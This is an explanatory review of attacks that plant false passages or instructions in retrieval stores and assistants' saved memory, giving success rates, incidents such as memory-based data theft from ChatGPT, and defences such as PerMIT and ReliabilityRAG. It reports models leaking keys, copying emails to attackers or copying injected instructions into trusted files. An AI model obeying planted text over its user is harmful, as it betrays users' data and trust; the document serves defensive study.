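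BM25, the search formula based on shared words, was immune to these passages but not to ones that share the question's words. When Sung and colleagues planted five such documents, BM25 returned at least one in its top ten for every question in the scientific collection and 88% in the medical one. BGE-small, a small modern retriever, did no better, returning at least one for 99–100% of questions in both collections.

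### When one passage is enough

Outnumbering the genuine passages takes effort and leaves more traces, so Zhang and colleagues limited the planter to one passage per question. A single passage of Zou and colleagues' type reached the top five results for 99% of the questions from Natural Questions, but it succeeded on only 52–69%, depending on the model. When the passage was retrieved, the models followed it in 53–70% of cases (the success rate divided by 0.99), so most failures came from the generation condition.

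Zhang and colleagues' own passages also gave the model a reason to discount the genuine passages around them. The search returned these passages about as often, but the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 and three versions of GPT-4 rose to 85–97% on Natural Questions and 84–98% across all three datasets. The planter must know the correct answer as well as the false one, which is rarely an obstacle.

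A single planted passage among five succeeded about half the time when it only asserted the false answer, and nearly always when it also undermined the other passages. The models were evidently responding to more than the share of passages supporting each answer. As in the experiments on stated authority, they gave weight to claims that no one had verified.

False text can also change answers without being designed for a retrieval system. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used health questions and documents from two public evaluations of search engines, in which human assessors had marked each document as helpful or harmful. They added harmful documents that a language model had written to look credible. They gave the documents directly to the models, so they tested only the generation condition.

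The misleading documents made the answers substantially less accurate, but the models largely kept their accuracy when helpful documents were also present. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, which Amirshahi and colleagues attribute to safety training. For most health topics, accuracy therefore depends heavily on whether the search returns a helpful document along with the misleading one.

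### Chunking, reranking and retrieval depth

The systems in these experiments were simpler than many in commercial use. Deployed systems often cut documents into short pieces, or chunks, before indexing them. Many also add a reranker, a second model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the results. Reranking is more accurate than comparing stored vectors but slower, so the system applies it only to the passages the first search returns.

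Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested older attacks on both kinds of system, using six models. The table gives the range of success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 86–93% | 12–15% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 90–96% | 28–33% |
| Nie and colleagues' own attack | 91–96% | 92–96% |

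According to Nie and colleagues, the older attacks fail because they make a document as a whole resemble the question. Splitting the document into chunks separates the parts that get it retrieved from those that state the answer. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk of a PoisonedRAG document typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. A reranker also scores passages higher when they answer the question by themselves, and few of the chunks do.

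The size of the fall is still surprising. The passages in Zou and colleagues' own experiments were around 40 words long, so most would fit whole in a chunk of 256 characters. They also stated an answer outright, which a reranker should favor. Other researchers need to confirm the result before an operator relies on it.

The last row of the table matters more for security. Nie and colleagues designed their attack with chunking and reranking in mind, and these steps barely reduced its success. It worked on at least 88% of questions in all three datasets. The planter did not need to know the system's exact chunk size, but in the main version of the attack had stand-in models of the same type as the real retriever and reranker. With chunks of 128 characters, success fell to 80–86% of questions, or to 70–77% in systems that process the whole document before dividing its vectors into chunks. So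 chunking and reranking stop planters who ignore them and make the attack harder for the others.

Reranking for variety had less effect. Sung and colleagues tried a standard method that skips results too similar to those already chosen, but planted documents still reached the top ten as often as before, for 100% of questions in one collection and 91% in the other.

Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from five to 50, with five planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high given that only a tenth of the text the model received was planted. Planting more passages raised the rate again.

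Retrieving more passages did little to stop planted passages that undermine the others retrieved. Zhang and colleagues found that a single planted passage succeeded about as often among 30 retrieved passages, where it made up about 3% of the set, as among five. Adding correct passages cut the success rate of the older PoisonedRAG attack, using a single passage, from 69% to 14% (the paper's text gives 1%), but Zhang and colleagues' passages still succeeded on 80–81% of questions.

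### What current models would change

The newest models in these attack experiments are GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Among the models tested, newer ones were not clearly safer. In Nie and colleagues' tests with chunking and reranking, their attack succeeded on 96% of Natural Questions with DeepSeek-R1 and 93% with the much older LLaMA-2-7B.

For more recent models, the best available evidence covers only the generation condition. GPT-5.5 followed Jeripity Venkata's false sentences 99% of the time under an ordinary prompt, and 6% of the time when told to rely on its own knowledge. If a planted passage reached the prompt for 90% of questions, the attack would succeed about 89% of the time under the first prompt and 5% under the second. These estimates are rough, because no genuine passage competed with the false sentence in those tests.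 They suggest that the operator's instructions could matter more than the age of the model. However, a model that relies on its weights over its documents will also ignore corrections in those documents.

### Stores that don't work through the prompt

All the attack experiments that generated answers put the retrieved text in the prompt, and the others tested only the search. The two conditions also apply to other kinds of memory, but the formulas for those designs suggest that they would apply differently.

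In a kNN-LM, the number of planted entries should matter less than their distance from the current text. Each retrieved entry has a weight of exp(−d). Suppose m planted entries lie at distance d_p, and n genuine entries, all with the correct next word, lie at distance d_g. The planted share of the retrieved distribution is then

π = 1 / (1 + (n/m) × exp(−(d_g − d_p))).

One planted entry can outweigh 1,023 genuine ones if it is much closer to the query. A gap in distance of about 7 gives the planted word half of the probability, and a gap of 10 gives it 96%. But the genuine entries may be just as close, and the planted text has to outweigh them again at each word of a longer answer.

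The mixing weight λ takes the place of the generation condition. An operator can keep λ below 0.5 so that even unanimous planted entries cannot override a sufficiently confident model. A prompt-based system has no such fixed limit, and TRIME's basic formula doesn't limit the store's share either. But the mixing formula does not depend on whether a claim is plausible, so an absurd entry counts as much as a sensible one at the same distance, and telling the model to be sceptical would not lower λ.

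RETRO would be harder to target with a planted passage. It searches with the last 64 tokens rather than with a question, so an attacker would have to anticipate a whole stretch of text. But its retriever is the publicly available BERT, and the model was trained with two neighbours per chunk, so one planted passage could make up half of what it retrieves. It is uncertain how far the model would follow that passage, because RETRO readily copies words from its neighbours but seemed to rely too little on them when answering questions.

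LMLM probably has the weakest protection on the generation side. A lookup returns a single value, so the planted share of the retrieved set is either zero or 100%. The model is trained to copy that value, and the masked loss leaves little in the weights to contradict it. An attack should therefore succeed about as often as the planted triple is retrieved. Retrieval is the main obstacle, because the true triple is normally still in the database and matches the query at least as well as a false one. An attacker would do better to replace the true fact before it reaches the database. Zhao and colleagues used a model to extract their triples from Wikipedia, so a false edit present at the time of extraction could have become the only entry for that fact.

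## Memory the model writes itself, and entries that contain instructions

In PoisonedRAG and the later attacks, a person put false passages in the store. But an entry can also contain instructions, and many assistants now save their own notes on what they read. Someone with no access to an assistant's memory can therefore plant an instruction in text the assistant will read and have it take effect weeks later.

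### Statements and instructions reach the model as the same text

A memory entry can contain a claim, such as that a company's head office is in Lyon, or an instruction, such as to copy every invoice to an outside address. The model receives both in the same sequence of tokens as the operator's rules and the user's question, and only wording, position and labels indicate which parts it should follow.

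*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that put instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later retrieve, instead of typing them into the chat. Greshake and colleagues steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, with text on a page that the user had open. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed such prompts when they arrived in retrieved text. The paper demonstrates these attacks without reporting success rates.

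The problem is most serious where entries go into the prompt. An instruction in a kNN-LM's store could make the instruction's words more likely in the output, but the model never processes the entry as text that it might follow.

Notes about a user can work as instructions even when they are worded as statements. A note that the user prefers a certain brand is a statement, but an assistant acts on it whenever it recommends a product.

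### Who writes the entries

Persistent memory is a store that an assistant, rather than an operator, fills and then reads in later sessions. In ChatGPT, the model itself decides to save a note and calls a tool to do so. In Mem0, an open-source memory system, a separate program extracts facts from the conversation afterwards. Other agents automatically record every finished task. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep their memory in ordinary text files that both the user and the agent can edit.

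Greshake and colleagues showed early on that such a store can preserve an injected instruction. They gave a GPT-4 test application simple note storage and exposed it to text that instructed it to save part of the attack. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It then began following the planted instruction again, which in this harmless version made it talk like a pirate.

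### Four stages, each with its own rate

For a planted note to have an effect, the assistant must read the outside text, a note must be written, a later session must retrieve the note, and the model must act on it. For any one later session,

P(effect) = P(read) × P(written | read) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved).

Suppose an assistant that has read the text writes the note 90% of the time, a later session retrieves it 20% of the time, and the model acts on half of the notes it retrieves. The chance of an effect in any one later session is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9%. But a saved note can be retrieved in every later session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one effect in 20 of them is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or 79%. A tester who examines only the conversation in which the assistant read the text might see only a good summary.

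The overall figure also doesn't show which step provides the protection. For example, two assistants might both retrieve 90% of their saved notes. The first saves 5% of planted notes and acts on 90% of those it retrieves, while the second saves 90% and acts on 5%. Both are affected in about 4% of later sessions, but the first has little protection if a planted note reaches its memory another way, such as in a settings file that the user copied from a forum. The second accumulates instructions that it might follow if its task or underlying model changes.

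Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that the chance to plant a note ends before the model acts on it, so a check on a single turn cannot cover both the planting and the action. They also add stages for storage, spread to other agents and clean-up, since one note can leave copies in summaries and search indexes.

### How often assistants save planted notes

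Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) report some of the highest rates, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that shopped online, looked up medical records or answered multiple-choice questions. All users of an agent shared one memory, and the attacker was an ordinary user who could only send requests. The attacker tried to plant records that confused two items, so that a later question about one patient would bring up another patient's data. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests planted such a record. However, the medical and question-answering agents saved every completed task without the model deciding whether to, so for them the rate measures how often the agent produced the faulty reasoning.

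Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested assistants that do make that decision. The user shared a document containing text meant to make the assistant save a false note about the user, and an attempt succeeded if the assistant saved that note. In 500 of the tests the note concerned preferences, beliefs or conversational style, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as how to use a tool. The last two columns of the table show how often, in a later conversation on a related subject, the model acted on a note already in its prompt.

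| Model | Saved preference notes | Saved action notes | Followed preference notes | Followed action notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The saving rates depend heavily on the attack and on the software around the model. With a simpler attack from earlier research, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the preference notes. Its rate also fell when the researchers gave it a memory set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. When a separate program wrote the notes, the rates fell for every model, and those for preference notes ranged from 14% to 86%.

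Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their successful attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked, the results show that the problem exists in real products, but not how common it is.

A model that saves something may not save what the attacker wanted. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with simulated email and memory tools. The user asked the agent to look up the company's compliance rules and save them, and a planted document contained an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Of the 22 OpenAI and Google models, 17 saved the address in every run. GPT-5.6-luna saved something in all ten runs, but never the address. Claude Sonnet 4.6,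 Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 saved the address in one, two and four of ten runs, respectively, always as part of a security warning. A test that only counted saves would have put all of these models in the same category.

Coding agents seem to protect their memory files better. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in preliminary attempts, outside content rarely led Claude Code or Codex to overwrite these files, but it gives no rate.

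### Whether a later session finds the note

Some agents load their memory at the start of every session, which makes retrieval certain. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that HERMES, an agent that works this way, was much easier to attack than another agent, OpenClaw.

When the system selects which notes to put in the prompt, relevance matters most. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model make the selection, and it picked the planted note in 90–98% of conversations on a related subject but only 3–18% of unrelated ones.

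Other records in memory can keep a planted one from being retrieved. With one medical dataset, Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary requests in the shared memory from 25 to 100. The attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while the share of planted records stored fell only from 100% to 82.2%, so most of the drop came after storage. They suggest that the planted records are harder to retrieve because questions in this dataset are short and similar. With a second medical dataset and the shopping agent, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

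The PoisonedRAG attack barely weakened in a store of 21 million passages, because most of them were about other subjects. An assistant's notes about one person's recurring tasks probably compete more directly for retrieval, but a full memory still gives little protection. *MemPoison* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B with two memory systems. With 500 records in memory, its measure of corrupted behavior was still 39–44%, or about 21% when one of the systems searched by meaning alone. The agents also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly as the memory grew, because useful notes became harder to find.

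### Whether the model acts on it

The models in *Hidden in Memory* followed 60–89% of the action notes in their prompts when the notes were related to the task. Pulipaka and colleagues put these notes into memory themselves because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had saved too few for a reliable estimate. Although Claude rarely saved action notes, it followed most of the related ones that were already in memory.

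Across both stages combined, the attack changed the assistant's behavior on related subjects in 41–74% of conversations, depending on the model, and 3–66% of agent tasks. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded in at most 1% of conversations and 5% of agent tasks.

Gadgil and colleagues also started with the instruction already in memory. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted one of three instructions in its files: to add code that reveals the user's private key, to install an outdated package with known security flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for something ordinary. Each figure comes from ten trials:

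| Model | Revealed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The newer model from each company never revealed the key, but both usually installed the package, which looked like a routine project requirement. GPT-5.2 accepted the instruction as legitimate, told the user to carry out the installation, and in one example copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace, so its score of zero for the package does not indicate caution.

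A model can also appear safe because the task gave it no opportunity to act. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's address in all 40 of Leong's runs, but the last session asked only for a draft and supplied no content, and GPT-5.4 sent no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content and asked for the message to be sent, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs. GPT-5.6-sol went from 0 of 40 runs to 5 of 20, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0 of 40 to 6 of 20. For these two models, the wording of the note seemed to matter. They copied in the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where the note was a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 where it asked for verification, gave a warning or did not mention the address.

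Two faults in Leong's earlier tests had a similar effect. In one, the planted document was missing from the store, and 21 models sent nothing to the attacker in 210 runs. In the other, a software bug discarded the content of each saved note. When Leong reintroduced that bug on purpose, GPT-5.1 copied in the attacker in 0 of 10 runs, down from 10 of 10. In both cases an early stage of the attack always failed, so the overall success rate was zero, although the models' willingness to follow a stored instruction had not changed.

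### What a check on one conversation misses

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed planted text through long series of tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna carried out between 3 and 35 tasks per run, each in a new session, with one of five memory systems. The planted text appeared once, in the result of a tool that the agent used during the first task. The table gives results for text that the researchers had tuned to each memory system:

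| Memory system | Written to memory | Retrieved, per later session | Acted on when retrieved | Runs affected in the first session | Runs affected in any later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 19% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 25% | 67% |

With Graphiti and the tuned text, a tester who watched only the first session would have seen the attack work in 4% of runs, but it worked in a later session in 30%. The difference is partly because each run has several later sessions. The rate for a single later session was 0.31 × 0.30, or about 9%, still about twice the rate in the first. With untuned text, the first session was riskier than the average later one in all five systems.

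Effects also cluster within runs, so the calculation that assumes independent sessions is too simple. With untuned text and Letta, the attack worked in 15% of later sessions but only 17% of runs, so a few runs accounted for most of the successful attacks. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memories with about 50 ordinary conversations each, none of Letta's runs showed later effects, while 45% of Memora's still did.

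Planted text can spread within a memory, because an agent that acts on a note may save a record of what it did. Depending on the system, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved planted text got at least some of it from entries written or altered after the first session. Deleting the original note would not have removed those copies. An agent's ordinary work can have the same effect. When Gadgil and colleagues ran the private-key test over several sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5 added the harmful code in 60% of first attempts and 100% of second attempts, apparently because it found its earlier code and followed it as an example.

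Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it either. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time to reveal the key, but left the instruction in the file in all ten sequences. It tended to warn the user and ask before deleting anything, which is reasonable for an agent editing someone else's files. But if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a weaker model, that model will load the same instruction.

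### Why the studies seem to disagree

Whether planted text reaches memory depends greatly on what writes the entries, as GPT-5.6-Luna's results illustrate. The model never saved the attacker's address in Leong's ten runs, where it chose what to write. In Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo*, four of the five memory systems stored the planted text in at least 96% of runs with the same model. Those systems processed a record of each session after it ended, so the model had no chance to leave the planted text out. The two studies also counted differently, since Yang and colleagues included fragments and rewordings.

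GPT-5.5's results for writing to memory also varied between two different kinds of test. In *Hidden in Memory*, it saved 99.8% of the false preference notes, using a tool designed for saving facts about the user. The researchers had refined the text of that attack over many attempts. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil and colleagues found it hard to overwrite Codex's memory files, which direct the agent's work, but they made only preliminary attempts. A stronger attack might succeed, so this result is weak evidence that the files are safe.

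No single figure describes how readily GPT-5.5 follows planted notes. It acted on them in 0% of runs for the private key, 8 of 40 runs in Leong's email test, 79% of related agent tasks in *Hidden in Memory*, and 100% of runs for the credit card. Code that reveals a private key is plainly harmful, while a brand recommendation looks much like a real preference. Leong's task asked only for a draft.

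The results for Claude are more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved notes about actions in either study that tested it. But once an instruction was in memory, Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of action notes, and Opus 4.7 installed the flawed package in nine of ten trials. So these models seem to be protected mainly by being selective about what they save. Not all Claude models have this protection, since Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's address in 31 of Leong's 40 runs.

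Newer versions are not reliably safer. GPT-5 sent email to the attacker in one of ten runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all ten. Leong used one attack text and mostly ten runs per model, so smaller differences between models mean little.

### Incidents with assistants' saved memories

In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated in 2024 whether untrusted content could make ChatGPT save false memories. He then showed that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's macOS app send both sides of every later conversation to an attacker. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* reports that OpenAI introduced a partial fix, while BGR describes the problem as already fixed and notes that the attack worked only in the macOS app. Users' main warning was a "Memory updated" notice, which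 they could click to see what ChatGPT had saved.

Web content could still reach ChatGPT's memory in 2025. The security company Tenable found that instructions in places such as news site comments could lead ChatGPT to save new instructions to itself, which could then leak the user's other memories. ChatGPT browsed the web through a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the memories, but the attack still worked because ChatGPT processed what SearchGPT wrote. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* listed the weakness as unpatched. It was part of Tenable's wider investigation, *HackedGPT*, which described seven weaknesses and attack techniques in ChatGPT and found them present with GPT-5 as well. According to a news report that ThreatCluster reposted, OpenAI fixed some of the problems, but other techniques continued to work.

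Researchers at Radware, another security company, found a further weakness they called ZombieAgent. It let attackers use ChatGPT's memory and connections to other services to steal data and keep access to an account, without the user clicking anything. OpenAI patched it in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

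Other attacks changed memory files directly, so a model's refusal to save suspicious notes offers no protection against them. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's global memory, a change that affected every project and survived restarts. Anthropic closed that route in version 2.1.50. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a report by the security company Snyk on an actual campaign, in which attackers published malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills. The add-ons altered agents' memory files so that the attackers' instructions would persist.

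## Can a model follow its memory without following planted text?

The experiments on controllability and on planted text suggest an argument that it cannot:

1. A controllable model gives the answer that its memory states.
2. Outsiders can write to the memory.
3. The model weighs an entry by its content, not by who wrote it.
4. A few entries are enough to change an answer.

If all four premises hold, outsiders can choose what the model says on any subject they write about. Each premise holds only to a degree, and researchers have built defences against each. Stopping planted entries without also stopping genuine corrections is difficult because a model's next-word distribution depends only on the text it receives. If the prompt contains "The company's head office is in Lyon", the model computes the same probabilities whether the operator or a stranger wrote the sentence. A defence that uses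 the text alone can therefore distinguish planted entries from genuine corrections only if they differ in wording or in how well they fit the other entries.

### Letting the weights overrule an entry

If a model sometimes keeps its own answer, a memory entry no longer determines the model's output. Many researchers have instead tried to make models follow passages more closely, as KAFT does. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) measured a side effect of this in *FaithfulRAG*. They gave models passages that contradicted the knowledge in the models' weights and sorted the wrong answers into over-confidence errors, where the model ignores the passage and keeps its own answer, and incorrect matches, where it drops its own answer but takes the wrong one from the passage.

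| Method | Over-confidence errors, MuSiQue | Over-confidence errors, SQuAD | Incorrect matches, MuSiQue | Incorrect matches, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6% | 16.4% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| Prompt that stresses the passage | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Decoding that favors the passage | 7.3% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 16.4% |

Averaged over both methods and both datasets, over-confidence errors fell by 6.4 points and incorrect matches rose by 6.7, so the models made about as many errors as before.

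FaithfulRAG avoids this trade-off. The model first lists what it knows about the question as separate facts. A program then finds the parts of the passage that most resemble those facts, where any conflict should appear. The model answers from these parts, checks whether they are sufficient, adds more of the passage if they are not, and then reasons to a final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.9% on MuSiQue and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD. Both types of error became less common, and accuracy rose slightly even when the passage agreed with the weights.

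Closer adherence to the passage therefore doesn't have to cause more misreading. But these tests don't measure resistance to false text, because they count the altered passage's answer as correct. Without any passage, the same model scored only 11.2% on each dataset. FaithfulRAG makes a model more controllable, presumably by planted passages as much as by genuine ones.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user decide which source should win. Their method, intent-guided decoding, has two modes. In strict mode, the prompt instructs the model to answer from the passage. In truth mode, the prompt warns that the passage may be misleading and gives priority to the true answer. At each token, the system computes three next-word distributions: p_user from the ordinary prompt, p_ctx from a prompt that demands the passage's answer, and p_mem from the question alone, averaged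 over three wordings. It combines them as

p(word) ∝ p_user(word) × ( p_ctx(word) / p_mem(word) )^β.

A positive β favors the passage and a negative β favors the weights. The system keeps β near zero where p_ctx and p_mem agree. Where they conflict, the sign of β depends on the mode and on which distribution is more certain. The system reduces the magnitude of β if the favored source looks unreliable.

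Suppose "Lyon" and "Paris" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 under the ordinary prompt, 0.8 and 0.1 under the passage prompt, and 0.05 and 0.8 under the question alone. With β at −0.5, "Lyon" scores 0.6 × 16^(−0.5) = 0.15 and "Paris" scores 0.3 × 8^0.5 = 0.85, so the model writes "Paris". With β at +0.5, "Lyon" scores 2.4 and "Paris" scores 0.11, so the model writes "Lyon". If the answer from the weights is stable and much more probable than the passage's answer, the system skips this calculation and returns the answer from the weights.

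Jin and colleagues tested five open models. These are the ranges for Qwen3-32B, over three datasets in each row:

| Passages and mode | Answer counted as correct | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading passages, truth mode | The true answer | 10–27% | 50–75% |
| Accurate passages, truth mode | The true answer | 75–90% | 72–90% |
| Misleading passages, strict mode | The passage's answer | 63–99% | 73–100% |

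Across all five models, truth mode raised scores on misleading passages by up to 65.4 points and lowered them on accurate passages by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Strict mode, which is meant to make models follow the passage, improved adherence, and the models followed false passages as often as before or more often, by up to 18 points.

The loss of controllability is probably larger than the measured 0.6 to 7.2 points. Most of the misleading passages contradicted facts already stored in the models' weights. In truth mode, the share of answers that repeated the false passage fell from 57.9% to 22.5%. The method could not distinguish such a passage from an operator's correction to a firmly stored fact, so the correction would presumably lose influence to a similar extent. The accurate passages don't test this, because many of them supplied answers that the models lacked. On two of the three datasets,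 Qwen3-32B answered only about a third of the questions correctly without a passage.

The method also depends on what the weights contain. Mistral-7B, whose weights held less of the relevant knowledge, recovered fewer true answers, and no model could use this method to reject a false entry about a company's private records. The operator needs access to the model's probabilities and must run the model several times per token. Jin and colleagues could recover more true answers by raising the maximum size of β, but the models then departed more often from correct passages.

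### Controlling who can write

An operator can prevent outsiders from adding text to the memory store, but not if the assistant has to search the web. When the system has to accept text from outsiders, it can record where that text came from and limit what that text can affect.

Researchers have done little work on defending the store itself. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defences by where each one acts first. In 42 of the attacks, the attacker starts by putting text in the store. Only four defences start there, by recording where text came from or by tracing a bad answer back to the passages that caused it. Tracing helps an operator delete a planted entry, but only after someone has noticed the bad answer.

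*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tracks where the text in an assistant's memory came from. It treats as trusted only what the user types and the exact text the user approves at a confirmation step called the gate. Everything from web pages, files and tools stays untrusted. A separate reader model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted text, and the main model receives only a handle, a reference it can pass along but can't read. Before the text behind a handle can be used, the system displays the exact text with its source and the user's original request, and asks the user, or a language model in the user's place, to approve it.

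Suppose a web page has planted a note in the agent's memory that invoices should also go to an outside address. When the agent later sends an invoice, it can pass that address to the email tool only after someone approves the address for that tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about the design. For the single-user version, they checked both in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof.

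- Action integrity: every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or text that the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
- Reasoning integrity: take two runs with the same starting state, user input, random choices and schedule, but with any differences at all in the hidden untrusted text. If the displays and decisions at the gate are the same, the main model's actions and replies are also the same.

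Together, the theorems mean that planted text can influence the model only through what appears at the gate. They assume that the labels record each text's true source, that stored text never changes and that the display is accurate. They also treat every approval as correct, so they offer no protection if the user approves a planted address by mistake. Text counts as "trusted" if its source is authorised, even if it is false, as when the user types a false statement in good faith. An approval covers a piece of text and a tool, with no limit on purpose or time, so once the user has approved an address for one email, the agent can use it in another without asking.

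Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted through one tool call takes effect in a later session. The table compares ordinary retrieval with PerMIT when the model itself makes the gate's decisions. Utility is the harmonic mean of scores on seven abilities, so it is zero if any score is zero.

| Model | Attack success, ordinary retrieval | Attack success, PerMIT | Utility, ordinary retrieval | Utility, PerMIT |
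|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 82 | 90 |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 0% | 67 | 87 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% | 0% | 54 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 0% | 99 | 79 |

The improvement for Kimi-K2.5 is large, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nothing to improve. The approvals explain only part of the improvement. The attack succeeded at most 10% of the time even when the gate accepted every request, so the separate reader and the handles seem to block most attacks before the gate makes any decision. PerMIT's reader also searches memory in a different way, which may account for the higher utility of three models. GPT-5.4's utility fell by 20 points, and with a small Qwen model at the gate, Kimi-K2.5's utility fell to as little as 50. An older policy with provable guarantees also stopped every attack on retrieval memory, but its utility was zero with all four models. Jiang and colleagues did not test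 attackers who adapt their text to get past the model at the gate.

PerMIT handles corrections better than decoding methods do because it can treat identical sentences differently depending on their source. A correction that the user types takes effect immediately, while the same sentence from a web page needs approval first. The drawback is that approval takes more work as the assistant needs more outside text.

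To reduce that work, PerMIT can pool approvals. Once N users have approved a shared entry, later users can rely on it without checking it again. If an attacker controls f accounts and each honest reviewer catches a planted entry with probability at least q, the chance that enough honest reviewers miss it is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f).

With N = 10, f = 3 and q = 0.7, this is 0.3⁷, or about 0.02%. The full bound adds a second term for disputed entries that a panel reinstates. In Jiang and colleagues' main simulation, the bound was 0.9% per attempt. The risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all use the same model. In a test on customer-service tasks with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries received enough approvals.

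### Giving the model information about the source

Models already give more weight to claims that sound authoritative, but anyone who writes an entry can make it sound that way. Training a model to rank its sources, as Li and colleagues suggested for KAFT, can help only if the system attaches labels that an entry's writer cannot imitate.

Xu and colleagues list methods that train a model to consider a source's credibility. They found that researchers rarely test a defence against attackers who know how it works. They name two notable exceptions: RobustRAG, a voting method, and RAGShield, which checks numerical claims across sources. A high score against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a trained ranking is robust, since an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

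Other defences separate instructions from data, so that the model uses retrieved text as information but doesn't obey commands in it. This could stop a note that orders the assistant to copy every invoice to an outside address, but not a passage that names Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI, because that passage contains no command, only information of the kind the model is meant to use. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injected instructions does not prevent false text from entering the store. Some instructions would also pass as data, such as Gadgil and colleagues' planted instruction to install a flawed package, which looked like an ordinary project requirement.

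CaMeL, a system from 2025, enforces the separation outside the model by planning a task without exposure to untrusted text and controlling what that text can affect. This can be too rigid when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. Jiang and colleagues report that CaMeL's utility was zero on AgentDyn, a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works.

Some of the best measured results come from a system that uses search rank as evidence about the source. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reason that a search engine's top results are harder to corrupt, because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Their system works in four steps:

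1. The model answers the question from each retrieved document separately. The system drops documents that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The system finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
4. The model answers the question again from that set alone.

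The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. The Natural Questions scores measure accuracy, and the biography scores are ratings out of 100.

| Task and method | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
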